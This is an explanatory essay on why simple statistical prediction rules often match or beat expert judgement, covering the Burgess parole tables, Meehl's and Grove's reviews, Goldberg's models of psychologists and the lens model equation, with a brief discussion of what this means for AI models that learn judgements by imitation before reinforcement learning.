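# Statistical prediction rules and expert judgement: why simple formulas often beat experts, and what this implies for reinforcement learning on top of imitation

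## What a statistical prediction rule is and what it is compared with

A statistical prediction rule is a fixed formula, usually fitted to past cases, that turns a few recorded facts about a case into a prediction, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or how well a student will do. Bishop and Trout (2005), in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, apply the term to formulas ranging from credit scores to rules for diagnosing brain damage. Since the 1920s researchers have compared such rules with experts who had the same facts, and the rules have usually done as well or better, even though most of them are very simple.

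In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared two applicants to graduate school. One has a score of 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American entrance test, and an undergraduate grade average of 3.3 out of 4. The other has 680 and 3.7. Most people on an admissions committee would agree that strength on one measure should make up for weakness on the other, but it is hard to judge whether 70 points on the test are worth more than 0.4 of a grade point. Dawes noted that few judges know how widely the two numbers vary among applicants, and that most know nothing of the studies on how well each one predicts success.

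With a linear rule, the committee fixes the exchange rate in advance. It first puts both numbers on a common scale. Suppose that applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 50, and that they average 3.5 in grades, with a standard deviation of 0.2. These four figures are invented for the illustration. A test score of 750 then lies two standard deviations above the average, so its standard score is +2.0, and a grade average of 3.3 lies one below, at −1.0. The rule multiplies each standard score by a number, its weight, and adds the results:

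prediction = (test weight × test standard score) + (grade weight × grade standard score)

| Applicant | Test, standard score | Grades, standard score | Sum with equal weights | Sum with the test counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 and 3.3 | +2.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 680 and 3.7 | +0.6 | +1.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

Equal weights favour the applicant with the better grades. Doubling the weight on the test reverses the order. With these figures, the order switches when the test counts for a little over 1.4 times as much as the grades.

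The test scores and grades need a common scale because adding the raw numbers would give 753.3 and 683.7, and the grades would hardly count. Dawes calls such a sum nonsensical. Real rules sometimes rescale more crudely. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a screening formula that the University of Oregon's psychology department disclosed to prospective applicants, which adds the average GRE score to 100 times the grade average. It gives the two applicants 1,080 and 1,050. With the invented spreads above, the formula weights the test two and a half times as heavily as the grades, though this isn't obvious from the formula itself.

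### Cues, criteria and weights

In the psychological studies, a cue is a recorded fact used to predict an outcome, and the outcome is called the criterion. Machine learning researchers call a cue a feature. For graduate admissions, the criterion might be first-year grades or, as in a study Dawes ran at Oregon, the ratings faculty later gave students, from 5 for "outstanding" to 1 for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty.

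A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. The validity of a set of predictions is its correlation with the criterion. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for, so a validity of 0.4 corresponds to 16 per cent. Some critics objected that this measure ignores the fact that turning away a good student and admitting a weak one may not be equally bad. Dawes answered that a school with a fixed number of places needs its applicants in the right order, and that a correlation reflects order well. That seems right for admissions but is less convincing for parole, where each release is a separate yes-or-no decision and the two possible mistakes harm very different people. Rating everybody too high by the same amount also does not lower a judge's validity.

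Rorer's *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures* describes the standard way for a medical school to set the weights. The school picks a criterion to predict and some cues that seem likely to be useful (test score, grades, interview rating), then gathers records of past students for whom it has both. A statistical procedure, most often linear regression, finds the weights that would have predicted those students' results with the smallest squared error. The school applies the same weights to new applicants, ranks them by predicted success and admits from the top until the places are filled.

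Weights that fit past students well may fit them partly by luck. With ten cues and eleven students, a regression can usually reproduce every result exactly and still be useless for predicting the twelfth student's result. Researchers therefore cross-validate a formula by testing it on cases they did not use to fit it. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) describes the usual form, in which researchers derive the weights from one sample, apply them to a second, and correlate the predictions with the outcomes there.

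A proper linear model is a weighted sum whose weights are fitted to the criterion. An improper linear model gets its weights some other way. They can be equal, chosen by intuition, set to imitate an expert's past judgements, or even random, provided that each has the right sign (plus if more of the cue points to a better outcome, minus if it points to a worse one). An early example is the parole study that the sociologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner and counted how many were favourable, as Grove and Meehl (1996) recount in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

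People use improper models partly because there may be too few past cases to fit weights to, or no criterion that anyone can measure. Dawes illustrates the second problem with a department that wants to admit students who will achieve "professional self-actualization". Nobody has defined this precisely, and even with a definition, the department would have to wait some twenty years after the doctorate to see who had achieved it. The department can still decide which cues ought to matter and in which direction, and add them up. This loses less accuracy than one might expect, because the exact weights usually matter little.

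A rule can also end in a category instead of a ranking. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg's rule for telling psychosis from neurosis uses five scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire for psychiatric patients. Bishop and Trout write it out in full, with the questionnaire's abbreviations for its scales:

x = (L + Pa + Sc) − (Hy + Pt)

If x is below 45, the diagnosis is neurosis; above 45, psychosis. Every weight is plus or minus one.

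### Choosing, coding and combining

The formula covers only part of the work of making a prediction. Someone must first choose the cues and code them, which means examining the case and recording each cue as a number or category. Coding a test score is trivial, but coding a biopsy takes years of training. A person can then combine the cues by thinking the case over or by calculating a sum.

In a 1974 dispute over police ammunition in Denver, different people did the three kinds of work. The police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said would stop an attacker more reliably. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the new bullets caused far worse injuries. Each side brought in its own ballistics experts and argued for or against each bullet as a whole. Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, divided the problem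 into parts. They asked the policymakers what mattered in a bullet, and the answers were stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three dimensions. Since the policymakers could not agree on weights, the researchers proposed equal ones. The bullet with the best total had more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it. The task was to make a choice rather than a forecast, and the weights could do little harm, because any sensible weighting would have picked one of the eight bullets that no rival beat on both stopping power and safety. Most of the gain probably came from separating the question of what matters in a bullet from the question of how each bullet performs.

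A rule may depend heavily on experts. Grove and Meehl state that a formula can use a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient is "withdrawn", like any other fact. One early rule for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy used 30 items. None was a test score, and some were as interpretive as a psychiatrist's view on whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then untreatable, the cues were pathologists' ratings of biopsy slides on nine dimensions. The same pathologists also gave an overall rating of severity. The study compared two ways of combining the nine ratings, by formula and by the pathologists' own judgement, and both relied on the pathologists' skill at reading slides.

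"Rule against expert" is therefore a misleading name for the comparison, which is only between ways of combining information. Dawes thought that combining also explained why rules often do better. In his view, people, and especially experts, are good at knowing what to look for and at coding it so that a higher number reliably points towards the same outcome, but they are poor at integrating information "from diverse and incomparable sources". He cited chess research which found that grandmasters consider no more moves than lesser experts do, but know which moves to consider.

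The line between coding and combining is not always sharp, as Dawes and colleagues concede. If a clinician reports an overall impression of a patient and a researcher enters it into the formula as one more cue, the clinician has already done much of the combining. Nearly every cue involves some human processing of this kind. In practice, researchers count as a cue anything the expert wrote down before making the final prediction, which is workable but a little arbitrary.

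### Meehl's question

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the comparison its lasting form in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates the book's question as whether an actuarial rule or clinical judgement predicts the future more accurately when a decision has a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed, suitable collection of data. An actuarial rule works from the rates at which things happened in the past. Clinical judgement is whatever informal thinking a specialist does. Rorer preferred to call it "subjective" because deans and parole boards do it too. Later researchers widened the actuarial side of the comparison. Grove and Meehl include any mechanical procedure that yields exactly reproducible predictions, including equal-weighted sums and computer programs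 that nobody fitted to past rates.

Limiting the outcomes to a short list excludes open-ended questions, such as what is troubling a patient, for which Meehl thought clinical skill indispensable. The expert and the formula must also work from the same data. Many studies relax this condition by giving the expert all the formula's data plus additional information, such as an interview. Dawes and colleagues point out that such a study gives a clear result only if the formula wins, because it did so with less information. If the expert wins, the extra information may be the reason, and a formula that included it might have won instead. They knew of no study that gave the formula more information than the expert.

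Formulas can use far more kinds of data now than in 1954. Recht notes that when Meehl looked back in 1986 on his book of that year, computers could barely recognise printed characters, whereas language models can now process whole electronic health records. Computers can therefore do some of the coding of patient information that once needed a clinician.

The two methods are scored by their average accuracy over many cases. A clinician may feel certain that a particular patient is different from the ones in the statistical table. Meehl's reply was to count how often the clinician is right when he feels that way, and to ignore the feeling if he is right less often than the table. Recht thinks that agreeing to score by averages largely decides the result in advance. Some clinicians have wanted to reject the comparison and say that they use both methods. Grove and Meehl answer with the example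 of a dental school applicant: the equation predicts that he will do well, and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly. The school cannot both admit and reject him, so it has to know which method is right more often.

### Models that copy people

The same question arises for AI systems that learn from people. In imitation learning, developers train a model to reproduce what people said or did. A language model, for example, first learns to continue human-written text. In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a score for its own outputs, such as whether a program it wrote passes its tests. Large tasks contain many small judgements. A model writing a grant proposal might produce four drafts, rate each out of ten and continue with the best. If it learned to rate drafts by copying people's ratings, the rating is an imitation-learned subroutine,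 meaning that the model learned this step of the larger task by imitation. The rating is also close to the kind of prediction Meehl had in mind. It has cues (a clear aim, a believable budget), weights, at least implicitly, and a criterion, which is whether the funder pays.

If Dawes was right about people, a model that copies their judgement may copy good cues together with poor weights. Studies of human judges alone cannot settle whether it does, or whether training on outcomes could then correct the weights. A model that copies thousands of people at once might lose some of their inconsistency before any further training. But a single score for a finished proposal gives little information about whether the rating step or something else went wrong, and for many tasks, as with Dawes's self-actualized professionals, nobody has an outcome to score.

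## Direct comparisons of rules and experts on the same cases

The oldest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is Burgess's parole study of 1928. Burgess used the official files of 3,000 men on parole from three Illinois prisons, a thousand from each. He took 21 facts about each man, including his offence, criminal record, work history and punishments in prison. Some of these facts required a good deal of interpretation. One was the man's "social type", which could be hobo, gangster, farm boy or ne'er-do-well. Vold (1931), in *Prediction Methods and Parole*, objected that the same man could easily be several of these at once.

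Vold also explains where the points came from. At Joliet prison, 28.4 per cent of the men broke their parole. The figure was 44.4 per cent for men with no work record, 30.3 for those who had done casual work, 24.3 for irregular work and 12.2 for regular work. Burgess gave a man one point if his group did better than the prison average, so regular or irregular work earned a point and the other two records earned nothing. He did the same with the other 20 facts and added up the points. Schuessler (1955), in *Parole Prediction*, reprints the resulting table, which covers the 1,000 Joliet men. With its percentages turned back into numbers of men, it comes to this:

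| Points | Men | Men who broke parole | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–21 | 68 | 1 | 1% |
| 14–15 | 140 | 3 | 2% |
| 13 | 91 | 8 | 9% |
| 12 | 106 | 16 | 15% |
| 11 | 110 | 25 | 23% |
| 10 | 88 | 30 | 34% |
| 7–9 | 287 | 126 | 44% |
| 5–6 | 85 | 57 | 67% |
| 2–4 | 25 | 19 | 76% |

One of the 68 men with 16 points or more broke his parole, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points. Burgess counted minor as well as major breaches, and the one in the top group was minor, though Recht describes the men who broke parole as having gone back to crime.

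Two prison psychiatrists had sorted men into likely violators, unlikely violators and doubtful cases. How the rule compares with the psychiatrists depends on how many points a man needs for the rule to predict success. Recht sets the cutoff at ten, but the figures in Meehl's 1954 book, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces, fit a cutoff of seven.

| Forecaster | Right when predicting success (per cent) | Right when predicting failure (per cent) |
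|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85 | 30 |
| Second psychiatrist | 80 | 51 |
| Rule, line at ten points | 86 | 51 |
| Rule, line at seven points | 76 | 69 |

With the cutoff at ten points, the rule does at least as well as each psychiatrist in both columns. With the cutoff at seven, it is somewhat worse at picking successes and much better at picking failures. The psychiatrists also had the advantage of setting aside doubtful cases, and Burgess did not report how many they set aside. If the rule had set aside everyone with 7 to 11 points, nearly half the men, it would have been right about 93 per cent of the time when it predicted success and 69 per cent when it predicted failure.

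But the rule also had an advantage, because Burgess worked out which facts deserved a point from the same men whose outcomes he then "predicted", and he did not cross-validate the table. Grove and Meehl play this down, partly because they say expert opinion had settled which facts were favourable. But Vold and Schuessler both describe the points as coming from the violation rates. Schuessler also reports that Barkev Sanders built a similar table from 5,683 federal prisoners and tried it on 2,838 men paroled in the following half-year. Violation rates fell steadily as scores rose in the first group, but the pattern was erratic in the second.

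The rule did not make parole very predictable either. Forecasting success for all 1,000 men would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. The rule is right for 72 per cent of them with the line at ten, and for 76 per cent with the line at seven. Schuessler reports that 22 published parole tables cut errors by only 16 per cent on average, compared with a blanket forecast. The points are more useful for ranking men than for yes-or-no predictions, since a parole board would presumably treat men with a 2 per cent violation rate differently from men with a 76 per cent rate. *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (Burgess, 1936) reports that Illinois brought prediction into its parole work in 1933, and that the Joliet table was in use by the time Burgess wrote. He added that the statistics had nearly always agreed with common sense about who was a good risk. The psychiatrists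 may well have known the same signs, but nobody recorded which of the 21 facts they used.

### Meehl's review of 1954

Meehl counted between 16 and 20 comparisons, depending on how strict the criteria are. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate. Grove and Meehl later explained that the exception, a study by Hovey and Stauffacher, had used inflated test statistics, and that Meehl should have scored it as a tie.

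Sarbin ran one of the more careful studies, on 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. A clerk put each student's high-school rank and aptitude test score into an equation that Sarbin had fitted to an earlier group. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, had the same two numbers, plus several more test scores, an eight-page form the student had filled in, notes from a preliminary interview and an interview of their own. For the women, the counsellors' predictions correlated 0.69 with first-term grades and the clerk's 0.70. For the men, the figures were 0.35 and 0.45. Grove and Meehl call the men's difference statistically significant, but Meehl did not in 1954. His earlier reading seems safer because the sample included only 73 men. The counsellors' extra information did not make their predictions more accurate than the clerk's for either group.

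At Harvard in 1936, Henry Chauncey had three members of the freshman dean's office predict the grades of 100 students, and compared their predictions with those of an equation that used school rank and entrance examination scores. All four sets of predictions had correlations with actual grades in the 0.60s. The equation came second, but the difference between it and the best staff member was too small to be meaningful.

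Another study in the book separates coding from combining more sharply than these do. Skilled readers of case records rated several fairly complex factors from a first interview with each client. A crude index of those ratings correlated 0.52 with later ratings of the clients' "movement" (roughly, their progress) in 47 cases not used to build the index. The same readers also predicted movement directly, by impression. Those predictions had no validity, and the readers did not agree with one another. The sample is small, but the readers are unlikely to have failed because they missed what was in the files, since the index used their own ratings.

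Meehl's conclusion was more cautious than people often suggest. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training or school, return to crime, or recovery from a major psychosis, and he thought Sarbin had generalised too strongly from them. Some studies had also skipped cross-validation, which makes an equation look more accurate than it is. On the other hand, only seven of the fifteen studies with several cues had fitted their weights by an efficient method. The other eight used weights chosen by judgement or another rough method, and a properly fitted formula might have done better.

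### Adding up the later studies

Meehl's book alarmed many clinicians and prompted many new comparisons. William Grove and colleagues later pooled such comparisons in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Grove and Meehl described it in 1996, and it was published in full in 2000. The team looked for studies of health or human behaviour, published in English since the 1920s, that reported the accuracy of at least one human prediction and one mechanical one. Both methods had to make predictions about the same people. The formula could have less information than the expert, but none that the expert lacked. They found 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. The judges ranged from complete beginners to medical specialists, and the outcomes from diagnoses to bankruptcies.

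Grove first put hit rates and correlations on a common scale. He converted correlations with Fisher's z, ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which turns a correlation of 0.50 into 0.55 and one of 0.57 into 0.65. Because some studies contained many comparisons, he used the median difference between human and mechanical accuracy within each study as its single result. He counted a difference of at least 0.1 as a clear win, which is the gap between correlations of 0.50 and 0.57, or between hit rates of 50 and 60 per cent. Recht puts the threshold at five percentage points, which is about right only when the expert already succeeds nine times in ten.

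Recht also reports a second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, which covered 48 predictions and considered only statistical rules, not other mechanical ones.

| Meta-analysis | Number | Rule clearly better | About equal | Expert clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 64 (47%) | 64 (47%) | 8 (6%) |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

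Recht quotes 46 and 48 per cent for Grove's first two categories from the full 2000 report, a trivial change. The two reviews probably share some studies, so they are not fully independent evidence. Recht's 2025 account still relies on their counts, and he thinks it would be hard to find a social-science result as robust.

In these figures, formulas are often better than experts and rarely worse, but "formulas beat experts" is a poor summary because ties are about as common as wins. In Grove's sample, 64 of 136 studies lay above the threshold, so the median study ranked only a few places below it. The typical advantage was therefore probably a little under ten percentage points where the expert was right about half the time. Recht adds that formulas are far ahead much more often than experts are.

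A model that copied these experts perfectly would be only as accurate as they were. Replacing its judgement with the formula would have made little difference in about half the studies and noticeably improved accuracy in most of the others. These gains are not an upper limit, because researchers tested only some of the possible formulas, and many of those were crude.

When a formula and an expert are equally accurate, whether the formula is the better choice depends on costs. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But Grove and Meehl mention a commercial service that charged about $30 to interpret a personality questionnaire by computer. A clinician paid $30 an hour who needed 10 to 40 minutes for the same job was cheaper.

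Once Grove allowed for how predictable each task was, the judges' experience and years of training made little or no difference. Formulas with fitted weights did best, while plain sums of raw scores did less well. Formulas in which one cue changes the effect of another did better than simple sums on average, but almost all of that extra advantage came from a single very large study by Goldberg. Without that study, it was about two percentage points.

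Human judgement seems to do somewhat worse in hiring and admissions than in the overall count. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, compared the two methods for predicting promotion, supervisors' ratings, training results and university grades. It found a consistent and substantial loss of validity when people combined the data by judgement. According to the abstract, as quoted by Decision Science News, this was true even of experts who knew the job and the organisation, and mechanical combination improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50 per cent. If that figure refers to the correlation itself, a formula would have a validity above 0.45 where a hypothetical committee had 0.30. The formula would then explain at least 20 per cent of the variation in performance, compared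 with the committee's 9 per cent. This is a large gain for an employer who hires many people, but most of the variation remains unexplained either way.

### The studies in which experts did better

The eight studies favouring clinicians came from different fields and professions, and Grove could find no obvious feature that they shared. He had hoped to find a kind of work in which people do better than formulas. Grove and Meehl attributed the eight results to chance and to the extra information that clinicians had in most of the studies.

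Chance must explain some of the eight studies that clinicians won, since small samples would produce a few such results even if the formula were always slightly better. If the two methods were equally good, the 72 clear wins should have split about evenly, not 64 to 8. The clinicians' information advantage explains less, because, as Grove and Meehl admit, they also had it in most of the studies they failed to win. Eight studies are also too few to show a pattern unless it is very strong. Experts could reliably do better at some narrow task, and a search of this kind could easily miss it if only one or two studies had examined that task.

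### Were the comparisons fair?

Meehl suggested that researchers might have tested the wrong experts. One study used a physician described only as Bavarian, and Meehl saw no reason to treat that physician's guesses as a fair sample of clinical judgement. Grove's later finding that experience hardly matters partly addresses this concern. It does not rule out a few exceptional clinicians, and only five of the early studies reported results for each clinician separately.

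In one comparison by Melton, 14 counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than a two-cue equation and three were more accurate, though not significantly so. Picking out the best three after seeing the results is not a fair test, because a few of 14 equally good forecasters will come out ahead by luck. Meehl wanted studies that followed the same clinicians over time, to see whether the most accurate ones stayed accurate. Grove and Meehl argue that if only one or two of a hundred clinicians have beaten the formula, a clinician without a track record has no grounds for thinking he is one of them.

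A more common complaint is that experts know things the formula isn't given. In most of the studies the clinicians did have extra material, and Grove and Meehl treat this as a bias in the clinicians' favour. That is fair only if the extra material does no harm. An interviewer who likes a candidate may give the interview far too much weight and predict worse than he would have from the file alone. So when an expert who has done an interview loses to a formula, the reason may be that the interview misled him rather than that he combined the shared facts badly. Studies that give both sides identical data are clearer evidence of how well experts combine facts.

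Schuessler describes an unusually direct test of how well personal knowledge predicts behaviour on parole. In the 1930s Ferris Laune argued that a prison file could not replace knowing a man well, and he asked inmates for their hunches about 150 fellow prisoners. By 1950 the parole outcomes of 110 of those men were known. The hunches were slightly less accurate than Burgess's method, and neither did much better than predicting from the overall violation rate. Prisoners may not be ideal experts, but these had lived alongside the men they were judging.

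Clinicians also object that coding a case loses detail. Grove and Meehl accept that a coded record loses some of the flavour of a written description, but reply that a researcher can code anything a person can write down, and that the lost flavour matters here only if it would have improved the prediction. An expert may sometimes notice a rare fact that settles a case, such as a broken leg, but such insights have not been enough to make experts more accurate than the rules over whole samples.

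A harder problem is that many of the outcomes are themselves human ratings. In Wittman's study of electroshock therapy, which used the 30-item scale, the psychiatric staff predicted how each patient would respond, and a staff meeting later judged how the patient had responded. Grove and Meehl suspect that the predictions influenced the later judgements, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were. Even so, the scale put about 81 per cent of the 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome groups, compared with about 45 per cent for the psychiatrists.

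In other settings the bias could favour the formula instead. Vold pointed out that some men who broke their parole never came to official attention. If parole officers watched men with long records more closely, they would catch them more often, and a formula that counted a long record against a man would seem more accurate than it was. The same might happen with job performance if supervisors were impressed by the credentials that a hiring formula rewards. In such cases the formula predicts the rater's view as well as the person's behaviour, and comparing hit rates cannot separate the two.

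Researchers also see outcomes only for people who were admitted or released. In Minnesota, roughly a third of prisoners got parole in the years Vold studied, and nobody can say how the rest would have behaved. This can make any method look less accurate, but it most affects the judgement of whoever made the selection. Suppose an admissions committee takes only applicants whom it rates at 8 or more out of 10. Among the admitted students its ratings run from 8 to 10, and such a narrow range will not correlate strongly with grades even if the committee judged very well. A formula that played no part in the decision will have a less restricted range of scores, so it will look better by comparison. This criticism applies to studies that score a committee on its own past admissions, but not to Sarbin's, because his counsellors had not chosen the students whose grades they predicted.

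Publication bias may explain some of the formulas' lead, but it would have to be enormous to explain all of it. Evening up Grove's count would take 56 unpublished studies in which clinicians clearly won, and clinicians upset by Meehl's book had good reason to publish results against him. Grove's selection of studies introduced a subtler bias, because he left out those that reported no significant difference between the two methods without giving accuracy figures. Most of these would have counted as ties, so the true share of ties is probably somewhat higher than 47 per cent.

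Robert Holt, whom Grove and Meehl cite for the opposing case, argued that clinicians aim to understand a person as well as predict what that person will do, and that comparing predictions misses much of their purpose. Grove and Meehl answer that understanding can guide treatment only if it leads to predictions. A clinician who recommends a drug or a course of therapy expects it to make a good outcome more likely, which is a prediction, even if an informal one. They apply the same argument to a therapist's choice between staying silent and offering an interpretation, since an experienced therapist will usually explain that choice by saying that a certain kind of remark tends to work.

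Their answer is convincing when someone has to choose among known options, but weaker for the open-ended work that Meehl had excluded from the comparison, such as thinking of a treatment that nobody had considered. If clinicians do better than the formula on some group of cases, Grove and Meehl suggest improving the formula by asking the clinicians which facts they relied on and adding those facts to it.

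## Regression models of the experts themselves

A hit rate can show that an expert did worse than a formula, but not why. He may give the cues the wrong weights, or he may apply sensible weights inconsistently, so that the same file gets a 7 on Monday and a 5 on Thursday. In the 1960s psychologists found they could tell these faults apart by fitting one formula to the outcomes and another to the expert's judgements.

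Suppose an admissions officer rates 100 applicants from a test score, a grade average and an interview mark. A researcher runs a linear regression that predicts the officer's ratings from these three cues, and its weights describe how the officer seems to use them. A second regression uses the same cues to predict the grades the applicants later earned, and its weights describe how the cues relate to those grades. The first regression gives the ratings the officer would give if he always applied his usual weights, and the second gives the best linear forecast of the grades.

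The first regression can predict the officer's judgements without describing how the officer reaches them. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) thought such models were probably inappropriate for explaining how clinicians combine cues, but he saw little dispute that they predict clinicians' judgements well. For many common clinical decisions, a simple regression predicted a judge's responses about as well as the judge's own reliability allowed.

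### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured the cues as a lens through which a judge sees an outcome that he cannot observe directly. In 1964 Tucker gave this picture the form of an equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, and most others in the field still use. It starts from what the two regressions do:

outcome = prediction from the cues + residual

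judgement = prediction from the cues + residual

If the judgements and outcomes are standardised to mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation, r_a, is the average product of judgement and outcome. Each is the sum of a regression's prediction and its residual, so r_a is the sum of four average products. Two of these pair a prediction with the other regression's residual. Both are zero, because a regression's residuals are uncorrelated with every cue and each prediction is a weighted sum of cues.

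That leaves the product of the two predictions and the product of the two residuals. Each equals a correlation times two standard deviations. The prediction of the outcome has a standard deviation of R_e, its correlation with the outcome, and the residual takes up the rest of the variance, 1 − R_e². The same holds for the judge, with R_s. So:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

| Term | Correlation between | What it measures |
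|---|---|---|
| r_a | judgements and outcomes | the judge's validity |
| R_e | outcomes and the best linear prediction from the cues | predictability of the task |
| R_s | judgements and the linear model of the judge | consistency |
| G | the two models' predictions | matching of the judge's weights to the best ones |
| C | the two sets of residuals | valid knowledge outside the linear model |

The equation is arithmetic and requires no psychological assumptions. It holds exactly for any judge as long as both regressions use the same cases and cues.

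The terms measure slightly less than their usual names suggest. R_s falls when a judge is erratic, but it also falls when he consistently follows a non-linear rule, such as rejecting anyone with a poor interview whatever the other marks. C is above zero if his departures from his own linear model tend to go in the right direction, perhaps because he noticed a decisive fact that the researcher left out of the cues. G compares predictions rather than weights, so it can be high even when the judge's weights are wrong. If two uncorrelated cues deserve weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and the judge reverses them, his model's predictions still correlate 0.8 with the best ones.

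The equation also gives the validity of the judge's linear model when the model replaces the judge. A formula applies its weights without error, so R_s becomes 1, the second term is zero, and the validity is G·R_e.

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

Judgemental bootstrapping means replacing an expert with a linear model of his own judgements. It is different from the statistical technique called the bootstrap. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, classes it as a type of expert system that turns an expert's rules into numbers by regressing his forecasts on the information he used.

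A model of an expert can be more accurate than the expert, even though it is fitted only to the expert's judgements and not to outcomes, because it leaves out random error. Goldberg argued that a clinician "has his days", when boredom, tiredness or illness makes him judge identical cases differently, and this inconsistency can only lower his accuracy. The model also leaves out any valid insight that a weighted sum cannot express, so whether it is more accurate than the clinician depends on the task.

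Goldberg tested this on a task that should have suited the clinicians. Meehl had collected personality questionnaire results for 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. He chose the problem because professional lore held that the pattern across the questionnaire's scales mattered, so adding up separate scales should have been a very poor substitute for reading that pattern. He had 29 clinical psychologists rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted weights for the 11 questionnaire scores to the psychologist's own ratings, then compared both the ratings and the resulting formula's predictions with the diagnoses.

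| Source of the predictions | Validity |
|---|---|
| Best linear weights for these patients | 0.46 |
| Goldberg's five-scale formula | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a psychologist | 0.43 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 |
| Model of that average | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a psychologist | 0.31 |
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model | 0.16 |
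| Least accurate psychologist | 0.14 |

The model did better than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. In the other four, the psychologist led by 0.01 or less. The model's gains were also small, 0.03 on average and never more than 0.07.

Goldberg's averages were 0.68 for matching, 0.46 for predictability, 0.77 for consistency and 0.08 for C. According to the equation, perfect consistency would have added about 0.07 to the typical psychologist's validity. The model had this consistency but left out what the psychologists saw beyond the linear rule, which was worth nearly 0.05, so its net advantage was 0.03. Meehl's lore about patterns was partly true, but the psychologists lost more validity by applying it unevenly than they gained from the patterns.

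Better weights would have helped much more. The best linear weights reached 0.46, which is 0.15 above the typical model's 0.31. Little of that gain is due to chance, because 861 patients are plenty for fitting 11 weights. Even the simple five-scale formula Goldberg published in 1965 came within 0.02 of the best weights and beat every psychologist.

Goldberg also cross-validated the models, because in practice they would be used to score cases the expert had not judged. Models built on half the patients and tested on the other half still beat their experts in 86 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 72 per cent when he built each model from only 86 patients. At the clinic where the psychologists were most accurate, he used just 33 patients to estimate 11 weights, and the models still won 62 per cent of comparisons.

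Averaging the judgements of all 29 psychologists gave a validity of 0.35, higher than that of the typical psychologist or the typical model. A model of this average was slightly less valid than the average itself. Averaging had already reduced the noise in individual judgements, raising consistency from 0.77 to 0.89, so a model had little noise left to remove. The insights that the psychologists shared survived the averaging, and C rose to 0.13. Goldberg suggested that pooling may generally be the stronger technique, though an inefficient one, because every judge must see every case.

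A model that learns from many people's judgements will resemble this average more than any one psychologist. In Goldberg's data, that would have added 0.07 but left most of the distance to 0.46, because averaging cannot correct errors in weighting that the psychologists shared. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will also weight it wrongly.

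### Averages over 259 tasks

Karelaia and Hogarth gathered lens model results from five decades of research. The averages below come from their 2007 working paper, which covers 259 tasks in 78 papers and nearly 320,000 judgements. The published article, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), reports 249 tasks and 86 papers and summarises the findings in much the same terms. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and most of the judges were novices. The groups in the table overlap.

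| Tasks | Number | Judge | Judge's own model | Best linear weights | Matching | Consistency | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| More than three cues | 97 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Field studies | 48 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Expert judges | 27 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| No practice trials | 67 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

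In the first row, the average judge has a validity of 0.55, which corresponds to about 30 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The judge's own weights, applied with perfect consistency, reach 0.64, or 41 per cent. The best linear weights, applied just as consistently, reach 0.79, or 62 per cent.

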